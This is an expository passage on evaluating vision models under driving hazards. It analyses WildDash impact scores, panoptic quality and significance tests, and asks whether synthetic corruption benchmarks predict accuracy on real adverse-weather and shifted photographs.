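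Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, extended the test to whole images. They used the shorter list of 117 stereo hazards, nine algorithms and five groups of datasets, two of which (Freiburg and Sintel) are computer-generated. For each hazard, the analysts chose the image that showed it most strongly and over the largest area. The algorithms tended to do badly on these images. The *Supplemental Material* compares 13 to 16 hazard images from each dataset with the same number of random images and with the easiest ones. The researchers conclude that a small set of difficult images is enough for a meaningful comparison of algorithms. Choosing images is much faster than drawing outlines, but it does not let researchers compare a hazard with the rest of the same scene.

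### WildDash and the impact score

The main task in *WildDash* is semantic segmentation, in which an algorithm assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) took the frames from YouTube dashcam videos that contained at least one hazardous situation. They chose 141 positive test images, which an algorithm should be able to handle, and 15 negative ones, which lie outside its task. They keep the correct labels secret so that nobody can tune an algorithm to them. Another 70 images with public labels are for checking an algorithm during development.

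The researchers first adapted the catalogue to segmentation. They wanted a separate result for every hazard, but they had too few images, and a single image often doesn't show the cause of a problem. For example, a blurred car may have been moving or out of focus. They therefore grouped the hazards into ten clusters and gave each image a severity level for each cluster. The level is "high" if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes the appearance of people or vehicles, "low" if it is present but does neither, and "none" if it is absent.

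Accuracy is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the algorithm and the annotators assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these values over all classes. The table shows the mIoU, in per cent, of a network trained on 18,000 images from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street scenes.

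| Hazard cluster | Examples | None | Low | High | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | motion, defocus, compression artefacts | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Road coverage | snow or leaves on the road, unusual markings | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Distortion | wide-angle lens | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Hood | the car's own engine cover in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | objects partly hidden or cut off | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
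| Overexposure | glare, halos | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | twilight, night | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Particles | fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |
| Windscreen | smudges, raindrops, reflections | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Variations | unusual vehicles or clothing | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |

The impact score in the last column is the relative loss of accuracy between images with little and with much of a hazard. Writing $m$ for the mIoU on each group of images, it is

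$$\text{impact} = 1 - \frac{\min(m_{\text{low}},\, m_{\text{high}})}{\max(m_{\text{none}},\, m_{\text{low}})}$$

For overexposure, the score is 1 − min(23.5, 17.0)/max(32.2, 23.5) = 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, so the network lost 47 per cent of its accuracy.

The formula printed in the 2018 paper swaps "none" and "high". It would give 1 − 23.5/23.5 = 0 for overexposure, the hazard with the largest published score. The version above reproduces nine of the ten published scores exactly and misses the windscreen score by 0.01, which rounding can explain. The WildDash website gives the same formula with the sign reversed, so losses appear as negative percentages.

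Low severity appears in both the numerator and the denominator because Zendel and colleagues regard these images as borderline cases. The smaller of "low" and "high" can never exceed "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" can never be less than "low", so the formula gives a positive loss unless accuracy stays the same or rises at each step from "none" to "low" to "high". Three different accuracies can fall in six orders, only one of which rises at each step, so if a hazard had no effect and every order were equally likely, the score would still show a loss five times out of six.

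For example, the network did better on heavily blurred images (32.8) than on sharp ones (31.0), but blur has an impact score of 0.08 because slightly blurred images had the lowest accuracy. The paper's text still lists blur among the high-impact hazards. Occlusion shows the same pattern, with 30.4 for severe cases and 26.4 for none. With only 141 images, impact scores below about 0.1 are hard to tell from chance. The large scores for overexposure, underexposure and the hood are more convincing because accuracy falls at each step in severity.

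The score for particles is surprisingly small, at 0.03. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to the cluster mixing fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and they planned to split the cluster. If they are right, the score is a poor measure of the effect of dense fog.

### Negative test cases

A vision system can also receive images for which no sensible answer exists, and it should report that it cannot interpret them. Negative test cases use images outside the system's task to check whether it does this. WildDash has 15, including a street scene turned upside down, an image with swapped colour channels, a close-up of a white wall, sensor noise, an anthill and an aquarium.

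Ordinary accuracy measures reward guessing, because they always count an admission of failure as wrong. For negative cases, Zendel and colleagues instead give an algorithm credit for marking pixels as invalid, and also for a sensible label where one exists, such as "road" for the road in the upside-down scene. The network trained on 18,000 Mapillary images scored 27.4 per cent under this rule. The same type of network scored 12.9 per cent after training on a smaller part of Mapillary, and 7.2 per cent after training on Cityscapes.

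On the upside-down street, the best network confused road and sky at the top of the image, apparently because it had learned where each normally appears. It was noticeably less confident on altered and irrelevant images than on ordinary ones, so an engineer could ignore its output when confidence is low. A corruption benchmark like ImageNet-C cannot test this, because every image keeps its original label, however badly it is corrupted.

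### Losses in WildDash 2

WildDash 2 has 5,032 driving scenes, more than 20 times as many as its predecessor. Of these, 4,256 are public and 776 form a hidden benchmark, which includes 144 negative test cases. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, collected the scenes from dashcam videos recorded in more than 150 countries. They kept the ten clusters and three severity levels but changed the task to panoptic segmentation, in which an algorithm labels every pixel and separates individual objects, such as two parked cars that touch in the image.

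The measure is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted segment matches a true one of the same class if their intersection over union is above 0.5. With $TP$ for the number of matches, $FP$ for predicted segments without a match and $FN$ for true segments without one,

$$PQ = \frac{\text{sum of the intersection over union of all matches}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

If an algorithm finds three of four cars with an average overlap of 0.8 and also reports a car that does not exist, its PQ for cars is 2.4/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 60 per cent.

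The researchers tested two versions of one network. They trained the first on Mapillary alone, then trained it further on a mixture of 3,618 WildDash 2 frames and 3,618 Mapillary frames to get the second. The table gives the relative loss of PQ for each hazard, calculated like the impact score, with p-values in brackets. The second column shows how many of the dataset's frames have the hazard at high severity.

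| Hazard | Frames with high severity (per cent) | Loss, Mapillary only (per cent) | Loss, mixed training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road coverage | 10.6 | 46.6 (0.0002) | 21.0 (0.0008) |
| Particles | 1.9 | 30.0 (0.0007) | 14.8 (0.0595) |
| Windscreen | 4.1 | 28.7 (0.0015) | 26.3 (0.0028) |
| Underexposure | 6.7 | 28.4 (0.0003) | 11.0 (0.0057) |
| Blur | 6.0 | 22.6 (0.0028) | 15.5 (0.0588) |
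| Overexposure | 8.2 | 15.7 (0.0060) | 6.7 (0.0595) |
| Variations | 0.5 | 12.3 (0.1502) | 6.1 (0.1115) |
| Hood | 18.9 | 8.8 (0.0694) | 6.3 (0.0191) |
| Occlusion | 41.0 | 3.3 (0.0202) | 2.6 (0.1165) |
| Distortion | 0.1 | 0.0 (0.0967) | 0.0 (0.0914) |

On WildDash 2, road coverage caused the largest loss for the Mapillary-trained network, but none of the 15 standard corruptions imitates it. The snow corruption adds snow in the air but not on the road, where it would hide lane markings and the edge between road and pavement. Testing this network only on Cityscapes-C would therefore have missed the condition that caused its largest loss. The blur and particle clusters have counterparts among the corruptions, and frost on the lens is a rough substitute for a dirty windscreen.

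The p-values come from a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the scores of individual frames in two severity groups. It takes every pair of frames, one from each group, and counts how often the frame with the hazard has the higher score. If the hazard makes no difference, this should happen in about half the pairs. For example, if three frames of clear roads score 50, 45 and 40, and three frames of covered roads score 42, 30 and 25, the covered road has the higher score in only one of the nine pairs (42 against 40). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from half, in either direction, if the hazard has no effect. Here it is 0.2, because 4 of the 20 ways to divide six ranked frames into two groups of three are at least as extreme. Three frames per group are too few for a firm conclusion, even when the groups barely overlap.

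Zendel and colleagues chose this test because it does not require normally distributed scores, matched frames or groups of equal size. They treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, which makes seven losses significant for the Mapillary-trained network and four for the network with mixed training. The paper's text also counts the hood as significant for the first network, but its p-value is 0.0694. Running ten tests per network makes false positives more likely. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.005. At that threshold, five losses remain significant for the first network (road coverage, particles, windscreen, underexposure and blur) and two for the second (road coverage and windscreen).

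A low p-value is good evidence that frames with the hazard tend to score lower, but it gives no margin of error for a figure such as 46.6 per cent. The researchers therefore go too far when they write that a significant p-value means the calculated losses can be trusted. Some of the groups are also small. If the 632 positive benchmark frames have the same mix of hazards as the whole dataset, only about 12 show severe particles and about three show severe variations.

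Finding more such frames takes a lot of manual work, so the researchers trained networks to recognise the hazards. This cut the effort of finding interesting frames about tenfold for six clusters, including road coverage and overexposure. Rare hazards remain a problem. The network for variations gave the right severity for 94.4 per cent of frames, but mostly by predicting "none". It correctly rated only 7 of the 60 frames with low severity and none of the 4 with high severity.

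### How stable the ranking of hazards is

The hazards rank very differently in WildDash 2 than in WildDash. Overexposure was the worst hazard in 2018 but the sixth worst for the Mapillary-trained network in 2022, while particles moved from last place to second. The rank correlation between the two lists is about −0.03, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. The reason for the difference is unclear because the tests used different images, networks, tasks and accuracy measures. At least one of the lists must be a poor guide to which hazard an engineer should work on first in a different system.

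The public leaderboard adds three more panoptic models. As of April 2026, WildDash listed these values, all in per cent:

| Model | PQ, positive cases | PQ, negative cases | Loss, road coverage | Loss, particles | Loss, windscreen | Loss, underexposure | Loss, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seamseg_rvcsubset | 32.4 | 15.1 | 23 | 22 | 39 | 24 | 21 |
| seamseg_mvd_ps | 32.1 | 13.4 | 18 | 42 | 39 | 28 | 19 |
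| EffPS_b1bs4_RVC | 28.2 | 11.2 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 20 | 9 |

A dirty or reflecting windscreen causes the largest loss for two of the three leaderboard models and the second largest for the other. Their losses from road coverage are between 9 and 23 per cent, far below the 46.6 per cent in the 2022 paper. Judging by its name, the second model appears to be the same kind of network as the one that lost 46.6 per cent, also trained on Mapillary, but it loses only 18 per cent. Buyers therefore have reason not to treat 46.6 per cent as typical even of similar networks. The finding that the windscreen seriously reduces performance looks more reliable, since it holds for both networks in the paper and all three on the leaderboard.

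EffPS has the smallest loss for six of the ten hazards but also the lowest PQ. Like the relative scores of corruption benchmarks, the impact score can make a weak model look good because the model has less accuracy to lose. Reducing each model's overall PQ by its windscreen loss gives a rough estimate of its PQ behind a dirty windscreen. This is 19 per cent for EffPS and 20 per cent for the first model, so the smaller loss does not make EffPS the better choice there. WildDash allows only three submissions in total and asks developers not to use them for tuning, which makes it hard to fit a model to the hidden images.

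### Hazards and unfamiliar places

The blurred and sharp images in WildDash show different streets, often in different countries and through different cameras. The data therefore cannot show the loss to expect on a blurred image compared with a similar sharp one, although the WildDash website interprets a 10 per cent loss from blur this way. ImageNet-C does make this comparison, using clean and artificially blurred versions of the same scene. The stereo experiment came closer to it with real images by using masks to compare areas within one image. Masks don't work for fog or darkness that affects the whole image. A dataset such as ACDC, which has matching images of the same places in good and bad conditions, is better for these conditions.

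Unfamiliar scenes alone can greatly lower a network's score. The 2018 network trained on Cityscapes, whose images come from Central European cities in uniform weather, reached an mIoU of 63.8 per cent on Cityscapes and 15.4 per cent on WildDash. Training on a similar number of Mapillary images from all over the world raised the WildDash score to 27.4 per cent. The hazards in the test images were the same for both networks, so the 12-point difference is due to their training.

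The effect of a hazard can be hard to separate from the effect of an unfamiliar scene, as in tunnels. The best network in the 2018 paper scored 19.6 per cent in tunnels and 31.3 per cent in cities. Zendel and colleagues suggest three reasons: tunnels are dark, their walls have little texture, and they are rare in the training data. Only the darkness is underexposure, but when annotators label a dark tunnel image as underexposed, a poor result on it lowers the underexposure score whatever the cause.

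Some of the losses in the WildDash 2 paper may come from unfamiliar conditions, since Mapillary consists mainly of daytime scenes in clear weather. Additional training on WildDash 2 frames cut the loss from road coverage from 46.6 to 21.0 per cent and the loss from underexposure from 28.4 to 11.0 per cent, but the loss from the windscreen fell only from 28.7 to 26.3 per cent. A plausible explanation is that a network can learn what a snowy road looks like but cannot recover information that a smear on the glass removes. If so, more training images would reduce the loss from road coverage, while the windscreen would need a better wiper or a second camera. This remains a hypothesis because the comparison covers only one network.

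The experiments give good evidence for the most modest of the three claims about field failures, that a catalogue can identify conditions in which vision systems do badly. They do not estimate how often such failures happen. The researchers picked the images for their difficulty, so the 10.6 per cent of frames with severe road coverage does not measure how often vehicles meet that condition. PQ also averages over 26 classes, including billboards and street lights, so a loss of 20 per cent could mean missed pedestrians or badly outlined pavements. The images come from other people's dashcams, with no record of what a car's own perception system detected at the time, so nobody can use these datasets to check whether the hazards with the largest losses are also the ones that cause errors on the road.

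## Comparing corruption scores with scores on real photographs

WildDash measures performance losses on real images, but it does not show whether a synthetic test would rank the same models in the same order. To find out, researchers score a group of models on corrupted images and on real photographs taken in bad conditions, then check whether the models that do well on one set also do well on the other.

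The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$. Write $x_i$ for the score of model $i$ on corrupted images, $y_i$ for its score on real ones, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for the means over all models. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they show no linear trend. Suppose four models score 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent on corrupted images and 25, 35, 30 and 50 per cent on real ones. The numerator is 350 and the denominator about 418, so $r$ is about 0.84. The four models form six pairs, and in five of them the model with the higher score on corrupted images also scores higher on real ones.

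If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected share of pairs in the right order is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This gives 82 per cent for $r = 0.84$, close to the five out of six in the example, and 50 per cent, which is chance level, for $r = 0$.

### Street scenes: Cityscapes-C and ACDC

Real test images take a long time to label. For *IDD-AW* (2023), Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues labelled 5,000 Indian street scenes in rain, fog, snow and low light. Each image typically took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, or 7,500 to 12,500 hours in total. Most earlier collections were tiny, such as Foggy Driving with 101 images and Nighttime Driving with 50. The main exception was ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, which has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 each for fog, rain, snow and night. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes real test sets for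 bad weather as relatively small.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) asked whether Cityscapes-C could replace such images. They measured the mIoU of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, both on ACDC and on the Cityscapes validation images under each of the 15 corruptions. They used only severity level 3 because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for the task. The table gives their correlations. The last two columns are calculated from $r$ with standard formulas, assuming 26 independent models.

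| Corruption score | Real score | $r$ | Pairs in the same order (per cent) | 95 per cent interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The number 26 is the count of different networks in their list of Cityscapes models, some of which they ran at two image sizes. These networks are not fully independent, as the intervals assume, because six are versions of one design, SegFormer, and another five are versions of InternImage. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

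Even so, the result for snow is strong, which is surprising because Agnihotri and colleagues note that the synthetic snow does not look much like real snow to a person. The results for fog and night are weak, and both intervals include zero. The night result is easy to understand because the brightness corruption makes an image lighter. Synthetic fog affects near and far objects equally, while real fog obscures distant objects more.

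Scores on synthetic frost appear to predict scores on real fog better than scores on synthetic fog do. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic frost and real fog may be moderately similar to a model, because the frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph. But the intervals for frost and fog overlap considerably, so the difference may be due to chance. Either way, a tester can't assume that a corruption represents the weather it is named after.

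The researchers also tried a worst-case score, the generalization ability measure (GAM), which is a model's lowest mIoU under any of the 15 corruptions. A model that scores 60 per cent in synthetic fog, 35 in snow, 12 in Gaussian noise and between 12 and 60 on the rest has a GAM of 12. The GAM correlated slightly more strongly with ACDC scores than the mean did. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing corruption hardly changes the GAM, whereas a mean would count the same weakness twice. However, the GAM depends on a single corruption, which may have nothing to do with the weather. Agnihotri and colleagues describe it as a method's worst possible performance, but it covers only 15 corruptions at medium strength, and a real road at night could easily be worse.

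Their conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy, and that researchers therefore do not need to go out and photograph bad conditions, is too strong. The caption of their main figure limits the conclusion to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models, and even there corruption scores would put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. ACDC also has only four conditions. A dirty windscreen is not among them, so agreement with ACDC is not evidence about that hazard, which caused one of the larger losses for all the models tested on WildDash 2.

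A longer paper from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), reports the same finding in its appendix. It uses the same design, severity level and two datasets, and refers readers to the shorter paper for details, so the two papers should count as one study.

### Clean accuracy as a rival explanation

A good segmentation model tends to do well on all kinds of images. U-Net, a 2015 design on the list, would probably do worse than InternImage, a 2023 design, on clean images, corrupted images and photographs of real snow. Scores on corrupted images and real snow would then rise together even if the corruptions had nothing in common with snow. If overall model quality fully explains the correlation, a tester could rank the models by their ordinary Cityscapes score and skip the corruptions.

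Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for clean accuracy, and there is reason to think it matters. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares clean accuracy with the worst-corruption score for segmentation models on ADE20K, a dataset of general scenes. It reports "some correlation" in the text but a strong correlation in the summary table. For 61 object detectors, it reports a strong correlation in both places.

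A partial correlation would settle the matter. It measures how closely two scores agree among models with the same clean accuracy. Writing $s$ for the synthetic score, $r$ in the subscript for the real score and $c$ for the clean score, it is

$$r_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}$$

The published value of $r_{sr}$ is 0.759, but the paper does not give the correlation of clean accuracy with each of the other two scores. Both correlations could plausibly be 0.5, 0.8 or 0.87. At 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.68 and the corruption test would be well worth running. At 0.8 it would be 0.33, and at 0.87 about zero.

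The weak correlation for fog is some evidence that at least one of the two fog scores depends on something other than the model's general quality. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with both scores and nothing else connected them, their correlation with each other would be 0.64, but the observed value is 0.349. This result doesn't help to decide how much of the 0.759 correlation for the mean is due to clean accuracy.

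Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, report results that help show how well clean accuracy alone predicts accuracy on real photographs. They trained five object detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without further training, using no synthetic corruptions. They measured accuracy as mean average precision, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives this precision in per cent for clear images and for ACDC as a whole, followed by the relative loss in each condition.

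| Detector | Clear | ACDC average | Loss, fog | Loss, rain | Loss, snow | Loss, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 50.1 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

The correlation between the first two columns of figures is 0.99. Much of this comes from DETR, which is far behind the others on both, but the correlation is still 0.90 without it. Clear-weather accuracy ranks nine of the ten pairs of detectors in the same order as ACDC. In the other pair, Faster R-CNN is less accurate than YOLOv8n in clear weather but more accurate on ACDC. Five detectors are too few to generalise from, but they show that a correlation of 0.759 is not impressive by itself, because clear-weather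 accuracy might do as well without extra testing. A corruption benchmark is worth the extra testing if it can predict exceptions like Faster R-CNN.

### Correlation and the size of the loss

If all four real scores in the invented example were half as high, $r$ would still be 0.84. A carmaker therefore cannot use a correlation to predict how much accuracy a detector will lose in snow. Only tests on real images can measure that loss, and the results vary widely between conditions. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, the detectors lost between 0 and 3 per cent of their accuracy in fog, 16 to 24 per cent in snow, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 50 to 63 per cent at night.

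Faster R-CNN lost 16 per cent on ACDC's snow images, close to the 15 per cent that Michaelis and colleagues found in real snow. The test sets and measures differ, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it adds to the evidence that the average loss on Cityscapes-C greatly overstates the loss in ordinary snow.

The losses on ACDC include the effect of different streets and cameras, because the clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC. That may be why fog appears to do almost no harm. The night figure is an average over four classes with equal weight, although the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, compared with 2,000 cars. Losses were 73 to 91 per cent for trucks, 77 to 88 per cent for buses and 22 to 34 per cent for cars, so the average greatly overstates the loss for cars.

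Unfamiliar streets can matter as much as the weather. Shaik and colleagues trained the segmentation model InternImage on several datasets and tested it on their images of bad weather in India. After training on Cityscapes, it reached an mIoU of 83 per cent on Cityscapes and 46 per cent on the Indian images. Training on ACDC, which has bad weather but European streets, raised the score on the Indian images only to 48 per cent, while training on Indian streets in clear daylight raised it to 54 per cent. In snow, however, the model trained on clear Indian streets did worst, with 33 per cent against 43 for the one trained on Cityscapes. A corruption benchmark holds the streets constant, so it does not measure this part of the loss.

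Two tests can rank models similarly but differ greatly in how much they lower the models' scores. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compares the usual corruptions with a newer set that takes the depth of the scene into account. Detectors that did well on average on one set also did well on the other, but most detectors failed almost completely on a few of the depth-based corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur.

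### Classifiers on ImageNet and real photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reached a much less favourable result for image classification some years earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that arises from real photography rather than from an image operation. The settings included several such shifts and 38 corruptions, averaged over the five severity levels.

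They controlled for clean accuracy from the start. For each set of real photographs, they took the 78 standard models, which had no special training for robustness, and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on that set from accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

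Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test images and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs. If standard models that score 80 per cent on ImageNet usually score 70 per cent on the new photographs, then a specially trained model that scores 80 per cent on ImageNet and 72 per cent on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 points.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice. If the special training in this example lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84 to 80 per cent, and the original model scored 75 per cent on the new photographs, then the training lowered accuracy on those photographs by 3 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness. They found a real case in models trained to resist deliberate attacks. On a test that counts a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames, these models had an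 average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network without the training.

The table shows how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy on four sets of real images ($r^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The last column gives the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on those images.

| Real images | Content | Fit of clean accuracy ($r^2$) | Correlation with corruption robustness ($r$) |
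|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | a repeat of the ImageNet collection process | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | single video frames | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | single video frames | 0.83 | 0.52 |

On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the corruption score adds almost nothing once clean accuracy is known. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 58 per cent of pairs in the right order. The correlations for video frames are higher, and Taori and colleagues leave the reason to future work. It may be that video frames contain motion blur and compression artefacts, which ImageNetV2 photographs mostly lack. Their results for specially trained networks fit this idea. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images scored 6.3 points higher on YTBB-Robust than the ordinary version, and one trained on Gaussian noise scored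 4.0 points higher. The gains did not carry over consistently to the other sets.

Averages over many corruptions could hide a few good predictors, so Taori and colleagues also examined corruptions individually. None consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly than most with robustness to the shifts between datasets, but training on either corruption did not make models substantially more robust to those shifts.

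Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, were more optimistic. They grouped 40 corruptions into six categories by how much training on one helps against another. They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and used 21 models to compare scores on each with scores on five sets of real or hand-made images. Benchmarks with more varied corruptions correlated better with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. When the six corruptions in a benchmark came from only two categories, the average correlation was 0.69 with ImageNetV2 and 0.70 with ObjectNet. When they came from all six categories, the averages were 0.75 and 0.76.

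These correlations are far higher than 0.24 and −0.01, but they measure something different. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy between clean and difficult images. More accurate models often lose less on both kinds of test, and this alone can make the two drops agree. The researchers recognise the problem and write that they checked that their models have comparable clean accuracy, but this is hard to reconcile with their list, which runs from the small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data. Their own selection of corruptions correlated more strongly than two existing benchmarks with results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, but less strongly with results on ImageNetV2 (0.79 against 0.86 and 0.92).

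They also calculated how well scores on different corruptions correlate across the 21 models, which may be more important for a test designer. The average correlation was 0.67 within a category but only 0.10 between categories. If robustness to blur is so weakly correlated with robustness to colour changes, there is little reason to expect an average over 15 corruptions to predict performance under a real condition that resembles none of them.

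The results also depend on what counts as a natural shift. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. They reported that DeepAugment, a training method based on synthetic image changes, improves results on it. Taori and colleagues found the same with their own measure, effective robustness. DeepAugment combined with the related method AugMix scored 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Here, training on synthetic changes did help with images that no corruption program produced. But in the earlier comparison by Laugros and colleagues, DeepAugment had the highest error on partly hidden objects, which drivers see far more often than paintings.

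### Training on corruptions that resemble the test

The easiest way to improve a corruption score is to train on similar corruptions. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici measured how much training on one corruption helps with others, using the ratio of accuracy on altered images to accuracy on clean ones. For an ordinary ResNet-18, training on Gaussian noise raised the score under salt-and-pepper noise from 0.79 to 0.98, and training on defocus blur raised the score under frosted glass blur from 0.74 to 0.98.

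This weakens the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions. A developer can follow the rule, train on speckle noise, and still gain on the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. The model does handle noise better, but its higher average can mislead a buyer into thinking it will also do better in rain.

Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this more generally. Mintun places image operations in a feature space, where operations with similar visual effects lie close together, and measures the distance between the training augmentations and the test corruptions. Models did better when this distance was smaller. Several training methods that did well on ImageNet-C did significantly worse on corruptions that look different from the benchmark's. Mintun concludes that such methods may not generalise well beyond the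 existing benchmark.

The same thing can happen with real weather. In experiments by Michaelis and colleagues, training only on repainted images raised the Cityscapes-C score but lowered accuracy in real snow. Repainting is not one of the 15 corruptions, so the score can rise without any gain in snow even when a model has not trained on close copies of the corruptions.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation (adding altered images to the training set) as a dominant approach in work on corruption robustness. A buyer who compares corruption scores should therefore ask which altered images each model was trained on.

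### Why the two sets of results differ

Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 for street scenes, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 and −0.01 for two sets of ordinary photographs. Both results can be right. The studies probably differ most in how they treated clean accuracy, since the first compared raw scores and the second removed what clean accuracy could explain. Taori and colleagues would almost certainly have found much higher correlations with raw scores, because clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 nearly perfectly and more accurate models usually do better on corrupted images too.

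The range of models has a similar effect. Suppose a model's real score equals its synthetic score plus an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' synthetic scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, $r$ is $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2}$, or 0.89. If the models are of similar quality and the standard deviation is 3 points, $r$ falls to $3/\sqrt{3^2+5^2}$, or 0.51, even though the synthetic test is just as accurate. The street-scene study compares designs from 2015 to 2023, which favours a high correlation. A carmaker with three good candidates of nearly equal clean accuracy is in the second situation and should expect a correlation below 0.759.

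The real images also differ in the kinds of change they contain. ACDC shows fog, night, rain and snow, and several corruptions try to imitate such conditions. ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate degradation, and ObjectNet changes the background and the viewpoint, which noise and blur cannot reproduce. The higher correlations for video frames are also consistent with corruptions being useful mainly where the real images are degraded in similar ways. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur.

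The models were also trained differently. Agnihotri and colleagues used networks trained on the normal Cityscapes images, without any tuning for corruption. The 204 models of Taori and colleagues include 86 with special training for robustness, some of them trained on the test corruptions. Among such models, a high corruption score may reflect little more than familiarity with the corruptions. If developers of driving systems start optimizing for Cityscapes-C, its correlation with ACDC could fall for the same reason.

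The task may also play a part. Segmentation depends on fine detail at the edges of objects, which noise and snowflakes destroy, whereas a classifier can often recognise a dog without that detail. None of these studies applied the same analysis to both tasks, so this explanation is a guess. A fair comparison would calculate effective robustness for the Cityscapes models, which requires their clean scores but no new photographs.

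### Newer models and recent tests

The classification results come from 2020 and 2021, and many current vision models learn from far larger collections of web images, which probably include many noisy, blurred and badly compressed pictures. Corruptions that were new to a network trained on ImageNet may be familiar to these models. If so, the test no longer measures how they handle unfamiliar corruptions. *LAION-C* (2025) is a separate benchmark meant for web-scale models, but a harder set of synthetic images can't by itself show whether its scores agree with scores on real difficult photographs.

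Taori and colleagues tested 30 models trained on extra data, some on up to a billion Instagram images. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. On the shifts between datasets, one model trained on Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23, slightly worse than the trend. These models are old, and the size of the gains may well have changed. But a large training set did not guarantee robustness, which is still a good reason to test each model on real images.

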